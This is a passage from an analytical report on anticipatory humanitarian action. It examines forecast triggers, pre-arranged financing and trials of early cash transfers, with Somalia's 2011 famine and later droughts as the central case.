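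The cost-loss rule can account for this if C includes the good the money would have done elsewhere. If a dollar spent on hungry people today prevents $2 of harm, the threshold in Wajir rises from 33 to 66 per cent.

People who will be hungry in six months also have a claim on the budget. If helping them late costs three times as much, an agency that always puts present hunger first will help fewer people in the long run. This argument depends on the savings from acting early being real, and they look much larger in southern Ethiopia than in Somalia.

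In southern Somalia in March 2011, however, the objection was weak, because so many people already needed aid that early money would have gone to hungry people whether or not the rains failed. The conflict between acting on a forecast and helping people who are already hungry is much greater where people are still eating normally and only the forecast is bad. Donors could avoid it by funding forecast-based aid with additional money, but when aid budgets are falling behind need, it is hard to tell whether a fund's money is additional.

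## How triggers, plans and money are agreed in advance

After concluding that early aid is worth paying for, an official still has to persuade a minister, find the money and choose an agency. In 2011, those steps took until the rains had failed and people were dying. With anticipatory action, donors and agencies take them before any crisis is in sight. They agree on a trigger, what each agency will do once a forecast reaches it, and the money that will pay for the work. Forecast-based financing is the funding part of this arrangement, which releases money when a forecast passes a set level, without a fresh appeal.

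The trigger is meant to remove the option of waiting, which officials still had in March 2011. People debate the threshold in advance, when nobody's career depends on the answer. Once the threshold is reached, officials pay by default. Because they are following an agreed rule, a false alarm is not any one official's mistake.

The plan lists the activities, the agency responsible for each and how long each takes to set up. This is meant to prevent slow starts and arguments such as the one over whether to provide food or cash. Committing money in advance is meant to address another problem, that agencies kept their appeal flat because they saw no sign that donors would pay for a bigger one.

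None of this gets an agency into territory whose rulers have banned it.

### From Uganda to the UN

After the famine, Bailey and the Independent Commission for Aid Impact both recommended arrangements of this kind. The Red Cross was already piloting a similar approach on a much smaller scale, tying modest sums to weather forecasts in a few countries. In Uganda in 2015, a flood forecast triggered the release of supplies for about 350 households. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) set up dedicated funding for such plans in 2018.

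The UN followed with its own pilots, which the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* traces to a March 2018 lecture by Mark Lowcock. He was then the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, and controlled the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a pool of donors' money for emergencies anywhere in the world. In 2019, Somalia got the first UN "framework", meaning a complete set of trigger, plan and money. According to Education Cannot Wait (2022), a fund for schooling in crises, the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) developed it with UN agencies, the Start Network of charities, the Red Cross and the World Bank.

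By 2025 there were 262 active frameworks worldwide, up from 154 a year earlier, according to the Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025*. But the number of people reached fell over the same year, from more than 17 million to 9.6 million.

### Who decides, who pays and who can refuse

The main designs differ most in who can still say no after the forecast arrives.

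| Design | Who sets the trigger | Who holds the money | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross early action protocols | The national Red Cross or Red Crescent society, with forecasters | The IFRC's emergency fund | The IFRC, when it reviews the protocol |
| CERF frameworks | The UN's coordinator in the country, with agencies and the government | CERF | The Emergency Relief Coordinator; in practice, sometimes the government |
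| Start Network | Member charities | A pooled fund that the network runs | A committee of members, for crises without a pre-agreed plan |
| African Risk Capacity | The insured government, using the insurer's drought model | An insurance company owned by its members | The insurer, if the model shows too small a loss |
| Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme | Kenya's drought authority | The Kenyan government and donors | Either, by not funding the extra payments |

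The Red Cross design supports a plan for the longest time. Its fund approves a full protocol for five years and a simplified one for two, and pays for stocks, training, the response and a review afterwards, according to CARE International's *The Gap Between Building Anticipatory Action Frameworks and Their Activation* (2026). But it limits how often a protocol can pay out. Cameroon's cholera protocol allows two activations in five years, so the response to a third outbreak in that period would need other funding. In Somalia, the Red Crescent's drought protocol pays for cash transfers and repairs to water points for 30,000 people (Anticipation Hub's *The Somali Red Crescent Society activates its Early Action Protocol for Drought*).

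CERF deals in larger sums. Under its rules (CERF, 2025), the UN's coordinator in a country requests a framework and the Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses it, usually for two years at first. The trigger should be set for a shock that happens once every three to five years, so that the money isn't spent on ordinary seasonal hunger. As of November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries.

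The Start Network runs two funding systems. In the older one, a member charity raises an alert about a coming crisis and other members quickly decide whether to fund a response. This allows early action, but members still make the decision only when the crisis is near. In the newer one, Start Ready, members agree triggers, plans and sums beforehand, and countries share one pool of money because they are unlikely to all need it at the same time.

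African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company, sells drought cover to governments. A government pays a premium and receives a payout if a computer model, working mainly from satellite rainfall data, estimates losses above an agreed level. The insurer therefore doesn't need proof that people are hungry before it pays. But if the model misses a crisis, as it did in Malawi in 2016, evidence of hunger doesn't trigger a payout. The money comes after the season, so it arrives after the drought but before most of the hunger.

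Kenya's programme pays regular cash to poor households in its dry northern counties. When satellites show that vegetation has fallen to a severe drought level, it extends payments to more households, many of which it registered years before. It responds to drought that has begun, not to a forecast, but it can pay quickly because the register and bank accounts are already in place. Southern Somalia in 2011 had no such register or accounts, though it did have the *hawala* money-transfer companies.

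### The Somalia framework on paper

The UN framework for Somalia is the closest thing to a direct answer to 2011, and the *Anticipatory Action Plan for Drought in Somalia* (2020) sets out its terms. The trigger used national projections that FSNAU and FEWS NET issued every quarter:

- more than 20 per cent of the population in IPC Phase 3 or worse; and
- either a further 5 per cent increase in the population in Phase 3, or 2.5 per cent of the population in Phase 4 or worse.

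OCHA later explained the rule that way, but the plan joined the conditions as "A and B or C", which could also mean that the Phase 4 figure was enough by itself. The plan also didn't specify whether "5 per cent" meant percentage points or a 5 per cent rise in the number of people.

These details would have mattered in 2011. In January of that year, FSNAU's estimate of people needing aid rose from about 2 million to 2.4 million. Using the UN's population figure of 7.5 million, the share in need rose from 27 to 32 per cent, which passes either version of the test. Using the 9.3 million that Checchi and Robinson preferred, it rose from 21.5 to 25.8 per cent, just short of five percentage points. The comparison is rough because the categories weren't identical to today's and these were estimates of current need. Still, the trigger would probably have released money about six months before the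 famine declaration. One weakness is that the 20 per cent condition was already met in August 2010, after an excellent harvest.

The plan listed dozens of activities. The lead times below run from the decision to the first delivery.

| Activity | Agency | Lead time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought-tolerant seed and tools | FAO | 45 days in the south, 90 in the north-west | $270–330 per household |
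| Treating livestock for disease | FAO | 60–75 days | $0.40 per animal |
| Livestock feed | FAO | 120 days | $110 per household |
| Cash transfers | FAO and WFP | 30 days if families are registered, up to 90 if not | Depends on local prices |
| Repairing boreholes | UNICEF and IOM (the UN's migration agency) | 4 weeks | $7.2m for 600,000 people |
| Extra food for young children | WFP | 1 month | $3.2m for 91,000 children |

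Some of these lead times are longer than the period the forecast covers. If feed takes four months to buy and move, feed ordered in response to a three-month projection will reach the herd after those three months.

Once the projections reached the trigger, the UN's coordinator in Somalia had one day to validate it, two days to estimate the impact and another day or two to adjust the plan. Agencies then had five days to prepare their application, and CERF had four to check and approve it. That makes 13 or 14 days, plus whatever time the Emergency Relief Coordinator took to set the total. Naming an official and giving them a one-day deadline was real progress from 2011, when there was confusion over who was supposed to decide.

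### The activation of 2020

The trigger was very nearly met in 2019. Projections in mid-2020 put 3.5 million people, or 22 per cent of the population, in Phase 3 or worse between July and September. The causes were floods, desert locusts and the COVID-19 pandemic, and there was no drought.

One of the plan's validation questions was whether drought was the main reason for reaching the trigger, because otherwise many of the agreed activities would be of little use. Drought was plainly not the main reason, but Lowcock activated the framework anyway on 19 June. CERF called it an exceptional activation and released $14.99 million.

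| Agency | Amount | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | $4.75m | Health care, wells, vitamins and minerals for children |
| WHO | $2.80m | Detecting and containing outbreaks |
| WFP | $2.79m | Cash for 89,514 people in Mogadishu, nutrition |
| FAO | $2.30m | Locust control, vaccine for goats |
| IOM | $2.05m | Boreholes and wells |
| UNHCR (the UN refugee agency) | $0.30m | Monitoring abuse and exclusion |

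FAO's project officially began on 17 July, 28 days after the decision and more than two weeks into the period of hunger that analysts had projected. WFP avoided some of the delay by using nutrition supplies it already had and replacing them when the money arrived. Pandemic restrictions also slowed work for almost everyone involved.

Agencies completed most of the planned work. They repaired 24 of the 30 boreholes and 68 of the 73 shallow wells they had planned to repair. FAO tripled its order of a locust pesticide and moved most of it to the regions where the locusts actually appeared. CERF also paid for six million doses of goat vaccine, which FAO delivered in October, but the money for injecting them was due from a different donor and arrived late. The vaccination campaign slipped from November to February 2021. Largely for this reason, the allocation had reached 638,718 people when CERF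 reported, less than half of the 1.3 million planned.

CERF also reported that the allocation had helped keep 500,000 people out of severe hunger. The figure is the gap between a projection of 2.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse in late 2020 and a later estimate of 1.6 million. This is weak evidence that the allocation helped, because projections for Somalia are often too severe and the $15 million was a small part of the more than $200 million that donors gave for the response. The $15 million was about 1.5 per cent of what agencies said they needed, and less than half of the $35 million that the UN pooled fund released in February 2011, which didn't prevent a famine.

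### What the reviewers found

*Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (Gettliffe, 2021) draws on 24 interviews and on meetings Gettliffe observed during the activation. Partners were glad of the money but frustrated at having to adapt a drought plan to three other emergencies, each with its own timetable. Nobody had set up consistent monitoring of the trigger or decided what to do if something other than drought set it off. Gettliffe thought it unclear how far the activities had reduced future harm rather than responded to harm already under way. She also found that agencies' capacity seemed to limit the work more than money did, which is a serious problem for a scheme whose main innovation is fast funding.

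Recipients were lukewarm about the help. Axiom's *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021) asked recipients of four of the projects how likely they were, on a scale of 0 to 10, to recommend the help to a friend. The average was between 4.6 and 5.1. Only 30 per cent of those IOM had helped said the help came early, compared with 55 per cent of those who got WFP's cash. Yet 70 per cent said the projects had improved their lives. Axiom couldn't explain the low scores, and some people may have misremembered after so many months. Respondents also said they had known 5 to 15 weeks ahead that a crisis was coming, which is as much notice as the official trigger gave.

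I don't think these findings are a case against paying in 2020, since 3.5 million people were facing hunger and the money was bound to be useful. But the activation tested how quickly CERF could pay and hardly tested the drought plan. CERF still lists the activation under "drought".

### 2021 and after

The next activation was for an actual drought. Projections for April to June 2021 put 21.5 per cent of Somalis in Phase 3 or worse and 3.2 per cent in Phase 4, and CERF released $20 million to seven UN agencies. One CERF record dates the allocation to 19 February and another to 26 April. If the first is when officials accepted the trigger and the second is when they approved the money, the process took about nine weeks instead of two. The agencies got the money in April, when the Gu rains normally begin, but the plan's calendar had called for seed money in January.

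CERF counts 661,166 people reached. About 518,000 of them were children, almost exactly the number health workers screened for malnutrition. About 84,000 children went on to treatment, so many of the people counted may have received little more than a screening.

The 2021 trigger also depended on an estimate of Somalia's population, which nobody has counted for decades. CERF's figures imply about 12.3 million Somalis in 2021 (2.65 million / 0.215) but 15.9 million in 2020 (3.5 million / 0.22). If analysts had used the larger population in 2021, the share in Phase 3 or worse would have been 16.7 per cent, too low to reach the trigger.

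Newer designs try to avoid the confusion of 2020. CERF's drought trigger for Afghanistan uses rainfall forecasts and drought measurements instead of hunger. GIScience's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia* combines a forecast of rainfall over 12 months with a projection of food insecurity, so that floods or locusts alone wouldn't set off the trigger. The German charity Welthungerhilfe's €300,000 plan for Somaliland uses the IPC's three-month projection, a drought index and what local people observe (Welthungerhilfe (2026)). The drought index and local observations give no advance notice, but they are hard to dispute.

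CERF lists the original framework as no longer active, and Somalia is not among the 20 countries with current commitments. CERF still sends money there early: $5 million in December 2024 ahead of a possible La Niña drought, as the Somali news site Sooha reported, and $10 million for "drought early action" in November 2025, according to CERF (2025). It announced another $10 million in June 2026 (Sooha's *UN allocates 10 million dollars to support Somalia* (2026)). Officials chose to make these payments after reading the forecasts, without a trigger agreed in advance. They may well have been good decisions, but Somalia, whose famine inspired the system, again depends on officials deciding case by case.

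### Where discretion returns

Storm frameworks come closest to being automatic. Haiti's framework releases money when forecasts show more than 42 mm of rain in 48 hours and winds of at least 64 knots within 230 km of the country. Before Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, CERF released $4 million for Cuba within four minutes of the forecast reaching the trigger. Drought has no such clear moment for action because it builds over months and several institutions measure it differently, so decisions can always be delayed for more discussion.

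When officials override an agreed trigger, they usually do so by disputing the data. CARE International learned from interviews that in Ethiopia in 2024, forecasts repeatedly reached the flood trigger in a WFP framework, but the national authorities refused to approve the activation because the forecasts conflicted with the government's own. The Somalia plan created the same risk by including a question about whether "any country-level data" disagreed with the forecast. In January 2011, an official could have answered yes by citing FSNAU's remark about leftover grain.

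Removing the question would be risky too, because triggers are sometimes wrong. Madagascar's Red Cross finished a cyclone framework in October 2025. Cyclone Fytia hit nine regions at the end of January without reaching the trigger, because it strengthened abruptly. The Red Cross and the government revised the thresholds at once, and the framework paid out before Cyclone Gezani struck on 10 February. Haiti's framework has a second trigger for such cases, based on observed rain and wind.

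Officials can also use discretion to narrow a response. At the end of 2025, a forecast put all 75 districts of Ethiopia's Somali region past the threshold for moderate drought. The outlook then improved, and in February the regional government and WFP activated the plan in two districts, with cash for 45,787 people (WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation*). Because no rule for updating was written down beforehand, an outsider can't easily tell whether this was a sensible update or a way to fit the response to the budget.

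How much an override weakens the commitment depends on who has to justify what. Most of the commitment's value survives if the money goes out unless a named person objects in writing within a day. But if several institutions must first agree that the trigger is valid, officials are in roughly the same position as in 2011.

Sometimes officials accept the trigger but there is no money to act on it. Aid workers distinguish "build" money, which pays for designing a framework, from "fuel" money, which pays for using it. Many charities' projects fund only the first. Some frameworks that count as active have no agreed sum, and Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3* lists them at $0. By the definition used here, these are contingency plans, and they do not solve the funding problem of 2011.

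CARE International surveyed staff who worked on 31 frameworks and found that 16 had never been activated, which it takes as a sign of a gap between building frameworks and using them. The number alone isn't enough to show this, because many of the frameworks were new. If a trigger should be reached one year in four, 56 per cent of frameworks will not have paid out after two years (0.75 × 0.75), and 11 of the 25 finished frameworks in the survey dated from 2025. At least 12 of the 15 activated frameworks were first used within a year of completion, when project money and trained staff were probably still in place, and this is stronger evidence of a gap.

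Even CERF doesn't hold cash for everything it has promised. If each of its frameworks has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of paying out in a given year, the $124.7 million commitment should cost $25 million to $42 million a year. In 2025 it had cost $38 million by mid-November. CERF can afford that in an average year, but one El Niño can bring drought or floods to many of the countries covered in the same year, and CERF expected an income of about $410 million in 2025, its lowest in a decade. It has been looking into insurance against a year when too many triggers are reached. According to CERF's *Climate Action Account*, published in May 2026, its commitments to climate-related frameworks alone had grown to $133.2 million.

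### Why war is hard to write into a trigger

War was the main reason the 2011 food crisis became a famine, yet all of CERF's current frameworks are for droughts, floods, storms or cholera. One reason is that war has no usable record to forecast from. Forecasters can compare this season's rain with decades of past seasons and estimate that a shortage this bad comes once in four years, but nobody can estimate the odds of an offensive this way, because its timing depends on commanders who want to keep it secret.

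The people who would have to approve the trigger may also be fighting the war. A government that rejects a flood forecast because it conflicts with official data is unlikely to accept a forecast that its own army will displace 200,000 people. An armed group could inflate or hide the number of displaced families if it knew that the count triggered funding. A plan also has to name who will deliver aid and where, and a change in the front line can make that plan useless overnight.

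Agencies use these arrangements in countries at war. According to the Anticipation Hub, at least 33 activations in 2024 took place in fragile or violent settings. Most such plans respond to natural hazards in places at war, but a few address the effects of conflict. CERF's cholera framework for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, includes monitoring for outbreaks that can follow when people flee and lose access to clean water.

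Somalia's hunger trigger did something similar, which complicates the reviewers' advice. A trigger tied only to rainfall avoids the confusion of 2020, but it would miss a famine caused mainly by a blockade. A projection of hunger includes the effects of war, prices and disease as well as drought, but agencies can't tell from it which plan to use. A country like Somalia is probably better served by a hunger trigger that releases the money and several plans to choose from, one for each likely cause.

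ODI's *Twelve ways to take anticipatory action to scale* (2025) goes further and argues that tying funds to one set of national triggers is incompatible with the flexibility that local conditions demand. The cash programme of 2011–12 supports this view, since local organisations delivered a larger share of their payments in al-Shabaab's areas than international ones did. Local groups could act when a road opened or a commander relented. But funding that depends on someone's judgement can also be delayed, as it was in 2011.

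## What anticipatory action has achieved

Supporters of anticipatory action often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that aid helps people in a crisis, that the same aid helps more if it comes earlier, and that a pre-agreed trigger makes it come earlier. If families who got early cash do better than families who got nothing, that shows cash helps, but the same cash might have done as much good a month later. To test the effect of timing, researchers have to give two groups the same sum at different times. To test the trigger, they would have to compare aid that had one with aid that didn't, which none of the trials below did.

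### Bangladesh, July 2020

The best-known case is a UN pilot on the Jamuna River, which the Emergency Relief Coordinator approved on 26 June 2020. The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, relied on forecasts for a single gauging station. Agencies would prepare if the ten-day forecast showed more than a 50 per cent chance that the river would carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, a flow that occurs about once in five years. They would pay if the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

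The forecast reached the readiness level on 4 July, eight days after the plan was approved, and the payment level on 11 July. WFP then sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks' spending on food) to the mobile wallets of 23,434 poor households. More than half were paid on 14 July. On average, households received the money seven days before the water peaked in their village. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

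Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, used a comparison group that WFP had created by accident. WFP had time to sign up only one wallet company, bKash, so it couldn't pay households on its lists that had no active bKash account. Ten to twelve weeks later, the researchers telephoned 6,803 households that had been sent cash and 2,235 that had not.

Children in households sent cash were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. About 80 per cent of children in the other households had done so, so WFP had to pay roughly 25 households for the children in one more household to eat three meals. The effect during the flood was much larger. Almost a third of households without the cash said they had gone at least a whole day without food, and those with it were 62 per cent less likely to report this, though households were recalling the flood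 five months later.

The families also used the money to prepare. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that they were 24 per cent more likely to move livestock to safety and 12.5 per cent more likely to evacuate people. They lost fewer animals, crops and belongings. The cash may have worked partly as a warning, since only 60 per cent of the other households had received a warning.

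The households weren't randomly assigned to receive cash, and nobody had surveyed them before the flood. Those with active accounts were slightly better educated and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Life satisfaction was 18.7 per cent higher among recipients, but the originally planned measure of well-being, which included sleep, showed no effect. However, 12 per cent of the comparison group said they had also received WFP cash, which would make the measured effects too small.

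Most of the study's results compare early cash with no cash. The team had planned to compare early cash with cash sent after the flood, but dropped this comparison after finding that WFP had chosen the later recipients differently. The team did find that adults ate better the earlier the money arrived relative to the local flood peak, but calls this analysis exploratory.

### Drought

The evidence is thinner for drought, the hazard most closely linked to famine. The strongest trial was in Niger, where satellite data triggered a pilot in October 2021. In *The Earlier the Better?*, Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to receive either large payments before the lean season, the usual aid during it, or smaller payments all year. Over the months before and during the lean season combined, the large early payments improved people's welfare and peace of mind the most.

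Early payment involved a trade-off. *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, a presentation by Pople, Premand and colleagues, shows that the early group ate better before the lean season and the other group ate better during it, when their money had just arrived. The early group's gain tended to be larger. By nine months after the lean season, the difference between the groups had gone, and paying early had no detectable effect on how people earned a living.

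An older trial in Niger had a more discouraging result. Aid agencies normally give cash there from June to September, but admissions of malnourished children to feeding programmes can start rising in March or April. Researchers tested whether starting the payments two months earlier would prevent malnutrition. Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger* reports that families had more to eat for a while but that there was no evidence of any further benefit from the earlier start. Trenouth (2022) found the standard schedule more cost-efficient. The trial used no forecast or trigger, but it is relevant because child malnutrition is one of the three conditions for Famine. None of the newer trials described here reports an effect on deaths.

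In Somalia, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) tested whether the size of each payment matters. Before a forecast drought, it gave some households $210 at once and others $70 a month for three months. Both groups ate better, but only the lump sum significantly reduced livestock losses, according to *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the charity Mercy Corps (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026). A single $70 payment covers little of the fodder a herder needs for a season.

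A second Somali study, *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?* (Niazi, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), found no such protection. It followed 1,635 households around Baidoa, in the region where Famine was declared in September 2011. It compared changes over three surveys in 2024 and 2025, weighting the households to make the groups more alike. Early cash improved food security at first, but the gain faded, and the cash had no significant effect on livestock deaths. It also made people less likely to move, by 5 percentage points in the second survey and 12 in the third.

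Niazi and colleagues treat the fall in movement as their central finding. The fall is good news if it means fewer families end up in Baidoa's camps. But herders also move to find pasture, and in 2011 many people reached aid by moving, so a family that stays put isn't always safer.

Two trials will add to the evidence. In Chad, where drought triggers were reached in April and May 2026, researchers are comparing cash alone with cash and seeds, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Cash, Crops and Climate*. A trial registered for Afghanistan will compare one lump-sum payment with two.

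### The same cash, sooner or later

The largest test of timing involved floods. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same WFP cash either around the time of a flood or some weeks later. The table compares their results with those of the drought trial in Niger and a flood trial in north-east Nigeria.

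| Trial | Earlier cash | Later cash | What earlier cash changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger, 2021–22 | Before the lean season | During the lean season | Better welfare overall, but no lasting difference |
| Nepal, 2022 ($115) | Mostly within two weeks after the flood peak | About six weeks after the peak | Better food and life satisfaction until the later group was paid |
| Bangladesh, 2024 ($41) | Two days before the peak | About a month after the peak | Less skimping on food, less borrowing, better mood until the later group was paid |
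| North-east Nigeria ($400) | Before the flood | After the flood | No difference in food consumption, but more preparation |

In the first survey in Nepal and Bangladesh, taken before the later group was paid, the early group's food score was 2.4 per cent higher. Its members were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, and they reported less anxiety and depression. Once both groups had been paid, their food and mental health scores were about the same, and in Nepal this was still true six months after the second payment.

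Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain, because the early group was better off for a while and no worse off later. Humphrey and Kurtz think the total gain from the same results may be "modest at best". These views are largely compatible, since a month or so of slightly better meals is a small benefit but worth having if early cash costs no more to deliver. The trial may also understate the benefit, because WFP's ordinary cash often arrives two or three months after a flood, later than the trial paid its main comparison group.

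The trial does not measure the cost of paying the wrong people. Both groups were chosen before the flood, so both included any households that the water missed. In ordinary aid, an agency can look at the damage first. Even in Bangladesh in 2020, in one of the worst floods in decades, 13 per cent of the comparison households reported no water at or above floor level. The flood came in all of these flood trials, so none of them shows what families do with the money after a false alarm, or how much that money would have helped people elsewhere.

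### Does early cash protect a livelihood?

A stronger argument for acting early is that some things can only be done before the shock, such as moving a family's goats out of the way of a flood.

The Nigerian trial is the best support for this. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a charity, gave farming households $400 either before or after floods in an area also affected by conflict. *Acting before disaster strikes* (Burke, Balana and Clingain) reports that households paid beforehand took more steps to prepare, such as strengthening shelters and getting ready to flee. They also invested more in productive assets and resorted less to harmful ways of coping. But they ate no better than those paid afterwards, and the trial hasn't measured whether the preparations left them better off in the long run. The IRC also helped to evaluate the programme, which it ran itself (Balana, Adeyanju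 and colleagues, *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience*, 2023).

Extreme winters in Mongolia can kill whole herds. A randomized study there, *Impacts of Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters*, found no overall effect on livestock, income, investment or consumption, though households that were poorer to begin with did benefit. An earlier Mongolian study of cash combined with veterinary kits found fewer animal deaths overall, but Pople and colleagues criticise its small sample and poorly matched comparison group.

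Humphrey and Kurtz theorise from the evidence that early cash protects livelihoods when the coming shock is severe, the payment is large, and people have a clear period in which to do something useful. Otherwise, they argue, it is just aid that arrives earlier. The theory is plausible and would be useful for designing programmes, but it rests on a handful of studies that differ in almost every respect. Humphrey and Kurtz acknowledge that none of these studies was designed to test the effect of severity.

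The claim about large payments looks the least secure. Niger's early payments were large but had no measurable effect on livelihoods, while a $53 payment in Bangladesh reduced animal and crop losses, at least compared with no cash. Humphrey and Kurtz also describe the flood payments in Nepal and Bangladesh as typically $40 to $60, though Nepal's was $115. The Somali lump-sum trial is better evidence because it changed only how the money was divided.

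### Does a trigger make aid arrive earlier?

In Bangladesh, anticipatory aid almost certainly arrived sooner than ordinary aid would have. WFP had sent all its early payments by the time the ordinary aid effort for the 2020 flood began on 4 August, after agencies had assessed the damage. The Bangladesh Red Crescent, which had its own trigger, was even faster. It received a forecast on 24 June and had paid 3,789 households by 4 July, according to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?*.

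The Center for Global Development credits pre-arranged money and triggers with removing the wait for agencies to raise funds, but they weren't the only reason aid arrived quickly. WFP used existing lists of poor households and paid them by phone, partly because the pandemic kept its staff from visiting. An agency with the same lists and phone payments but no trigger might also have responded in less than the 100 days it took in 2019.

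Elsewhere the gain was smaller. Niger's trigger is checked in October, months before the government's usual response plan, but arranging contracts then took about two months (World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*). In Nepal, fewer than half of the households meant to receive anticipatory payments had their money within three days after the flood peak. A trigger may not make aid arrive any earlier if officials can still refuse to act, as Ethiopia's did over a flood trigger in 2024.

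### Malawi's drought insurance

A trigger can also fail by not activating when it should. Malawi paid African Risk Capacity, the African Union's insurer, a premium of about $4.7 million for drought cover in the 2015–16 season. The insurer's model used rainfall to estimate how many people would go hungry, and it assumed that farmers were growing maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen.

El Niño then brought a severe drought. The president declared a national disaster in April 2016, and about 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, needed food aid. The model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, far too few for a payout.

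After the government objected, the insurer checked in the field and found that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in about 90 days. Varieties need water at different times, so rainfall that is enough for one can ruin another. Once it had corrected the variety in its model, the insurer estimated a much larger disaster and agreed in November to pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the declaration, and came to about $1.25 for each person in need.

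The satellites had measured the rain correctly. The mistake was about what farmers had planted, and someone could have caught it before the season by asking them. The government's policy was supposed to pay out without dispute, but the government had to argue for its money.

### How much money there is

Anticipatory action is still a very small part of humanitarian aid. By mid-November 2025, CERF had spent $38 million on it, about 9 per cent of the fund's expected income for the year. That was equal to about 0.3 per cent of the roughly $12 billion that UN-coordinated appeals received in 2025. This leaves out spending by the Red Cross, WFP (from its own funds), charities and governments, but even if they had together spent five times as much as CERF, the total would have been equal to only about 2 per cent.

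The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 have given agencies more reason to look for cheaper ways to help, but less money to act. Agencies added many frameworks in 2025, yet they reached over 40 per cent fewer people than the year before. Some of that fall may be due to which triggers the weather set off rather than a shortage of money.

Anticipatory action was short of money even before the cuts. In the early stages of the 2020–24 drought in the Horn of Africa, it got little funding relative to the size of the response, according to Veness and colleagues. Donors provided less than 40 per cent of the money requested for water and sanitation in 2021 and 2022, although repairing wells is a standard early action.

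### Floods, storms and famines

Critics mostly accept that anticipatory action works for floods and storms, but worry that agencies will extend it to crises it doesn't suit. Humphrey and Kurtz warn that expanding it everywhere could take money from longer-term work that reduces vulnerability. Anticipatory action frameworks already cover more people for drought than for any other hazard, according to the World Bank, so the approach has spread furthest where the evidence for it is weaker.

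River floods are very well suited to triggers because the water takes days to come downstream, gauges measure it, and people know to move their animals, buy food and leave. Bangladesh also had mobile money almost everywhere and a government that allowed the payments.

People facing drought in a country at war have few such clear choices. Somali herders in 2021 knew about the drought forecasts, but many hesitated to act on them. They would have lost part of the herd for nothing if they sold animals early and the rain came, and they might have walked into fighting if they moved to better pasture. Cash would have helped these families eat, but it would not have helped them decide which risk to take. Humphrey and Kurtz conclude that where dangers overlap like this, early aid may do no better than well-timed aid after the shock.

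The Nigerian trial shows that agencies can pay people early in a conflict area. IRC's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* describes it as the first experiment of its kind in such a place. But the payments were for floods, and the IRC could reach the villages. None of these studies tests early cash in a famine caused mainly by a siege or a ban on aid, where people may have nothing to buy with the money and those running the roadblocks control who gets through.

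## Somalia's later droughts, 2016 to 2026

Somalia has had three major droughts since the 2011 famine. Forecasters warned of famine in all three, but the UN did not declare a famine in any of them. Donors responded to the warnings much faster in 2017 than they had in 2011, but were slower again in 2022 and gave far less in 2026.

| | 2016–17 | 2020–23 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early drought warnings | Autumn 2016 | Late 2020 | October 2025 |
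| Warning of famine | January 2017 | By April 2022 | By April 2026 |
| Share of that year's appeal funded | 44% by mid-May 2017 | 4.4% by mid-April 2022 | 15% during the Gu rains, 31% by 23 September 2026 |
| Access | Good in the main towns, poor in al-Shabaab's areas | Much the same | Limited by fighting, with many services closed for lack of money |
| Outcome | No famine declared | Famine projected but never classified | No famine declared by late November 2026 |
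| Excess deaths | About 44,700 | About 43,000 in 2022 alone | No estimate yet |

### 2016–17: the money came early

The Deyr rains of late 2016 failed after a poor Gu season. On 16 January 2017 FEWS NET and FSNAU warned jointly that Famine was possible that year. Like the March 2011 alert, the warning described a worst case in which the next rains also failed, food became unaffordable and aid did not reach people.

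This time agencies asked for more money straight away. Their plan for the first half of 2017 would cost $825 million, and in May they raised the full-year appeal to $1.5 billion. By then donors had provided $667 million, more than twice what they had given by 20 July 2011. By mid-year, agencies were getting food aid to about three million people a month, compared with about 770,000 in July 2011.

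Many people still died in the crisis of 2017–18. A 2023 study by Warsame, Frison and Checchi of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine used 91 household surveys to estimate about 44,700 excess deaths. That is about a sixth of the toll in 2010–12, although the later estimate covers the whole country and the earlier one only the south and centre. As with the 2011 famine, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the crisis. Under the study's most pessimistic assumptions, the toll was 163,800.

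Earlier funding probably explains part of the improvement, since food reached far more people before deaths could climb as they had in 2011. This funding would have helped less without better access. Al-Shabaab still ruled much of the countryside, but it had lost Mogadishu, Baidoa and Kismayo, so agencies could work in the main towns and hungry people could travel there for help. Agencies had also stopped arguing over whether cash aid suited Somalia and were giving much of their aid as cash.

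The effect of the memory of 2011 is harder to judge. Officials often mentioned that famine when explaining why they acted, but they had other reasons to pay attention. South Sudan declared a famine in February 2017, and the UN was appealing for money for four countries at once. World food prices were also well below their 2011 peak. The available studies can't separate these causes, and nobody knows how many deaths early funding prevented.

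### 2020–23: a famine projected twice

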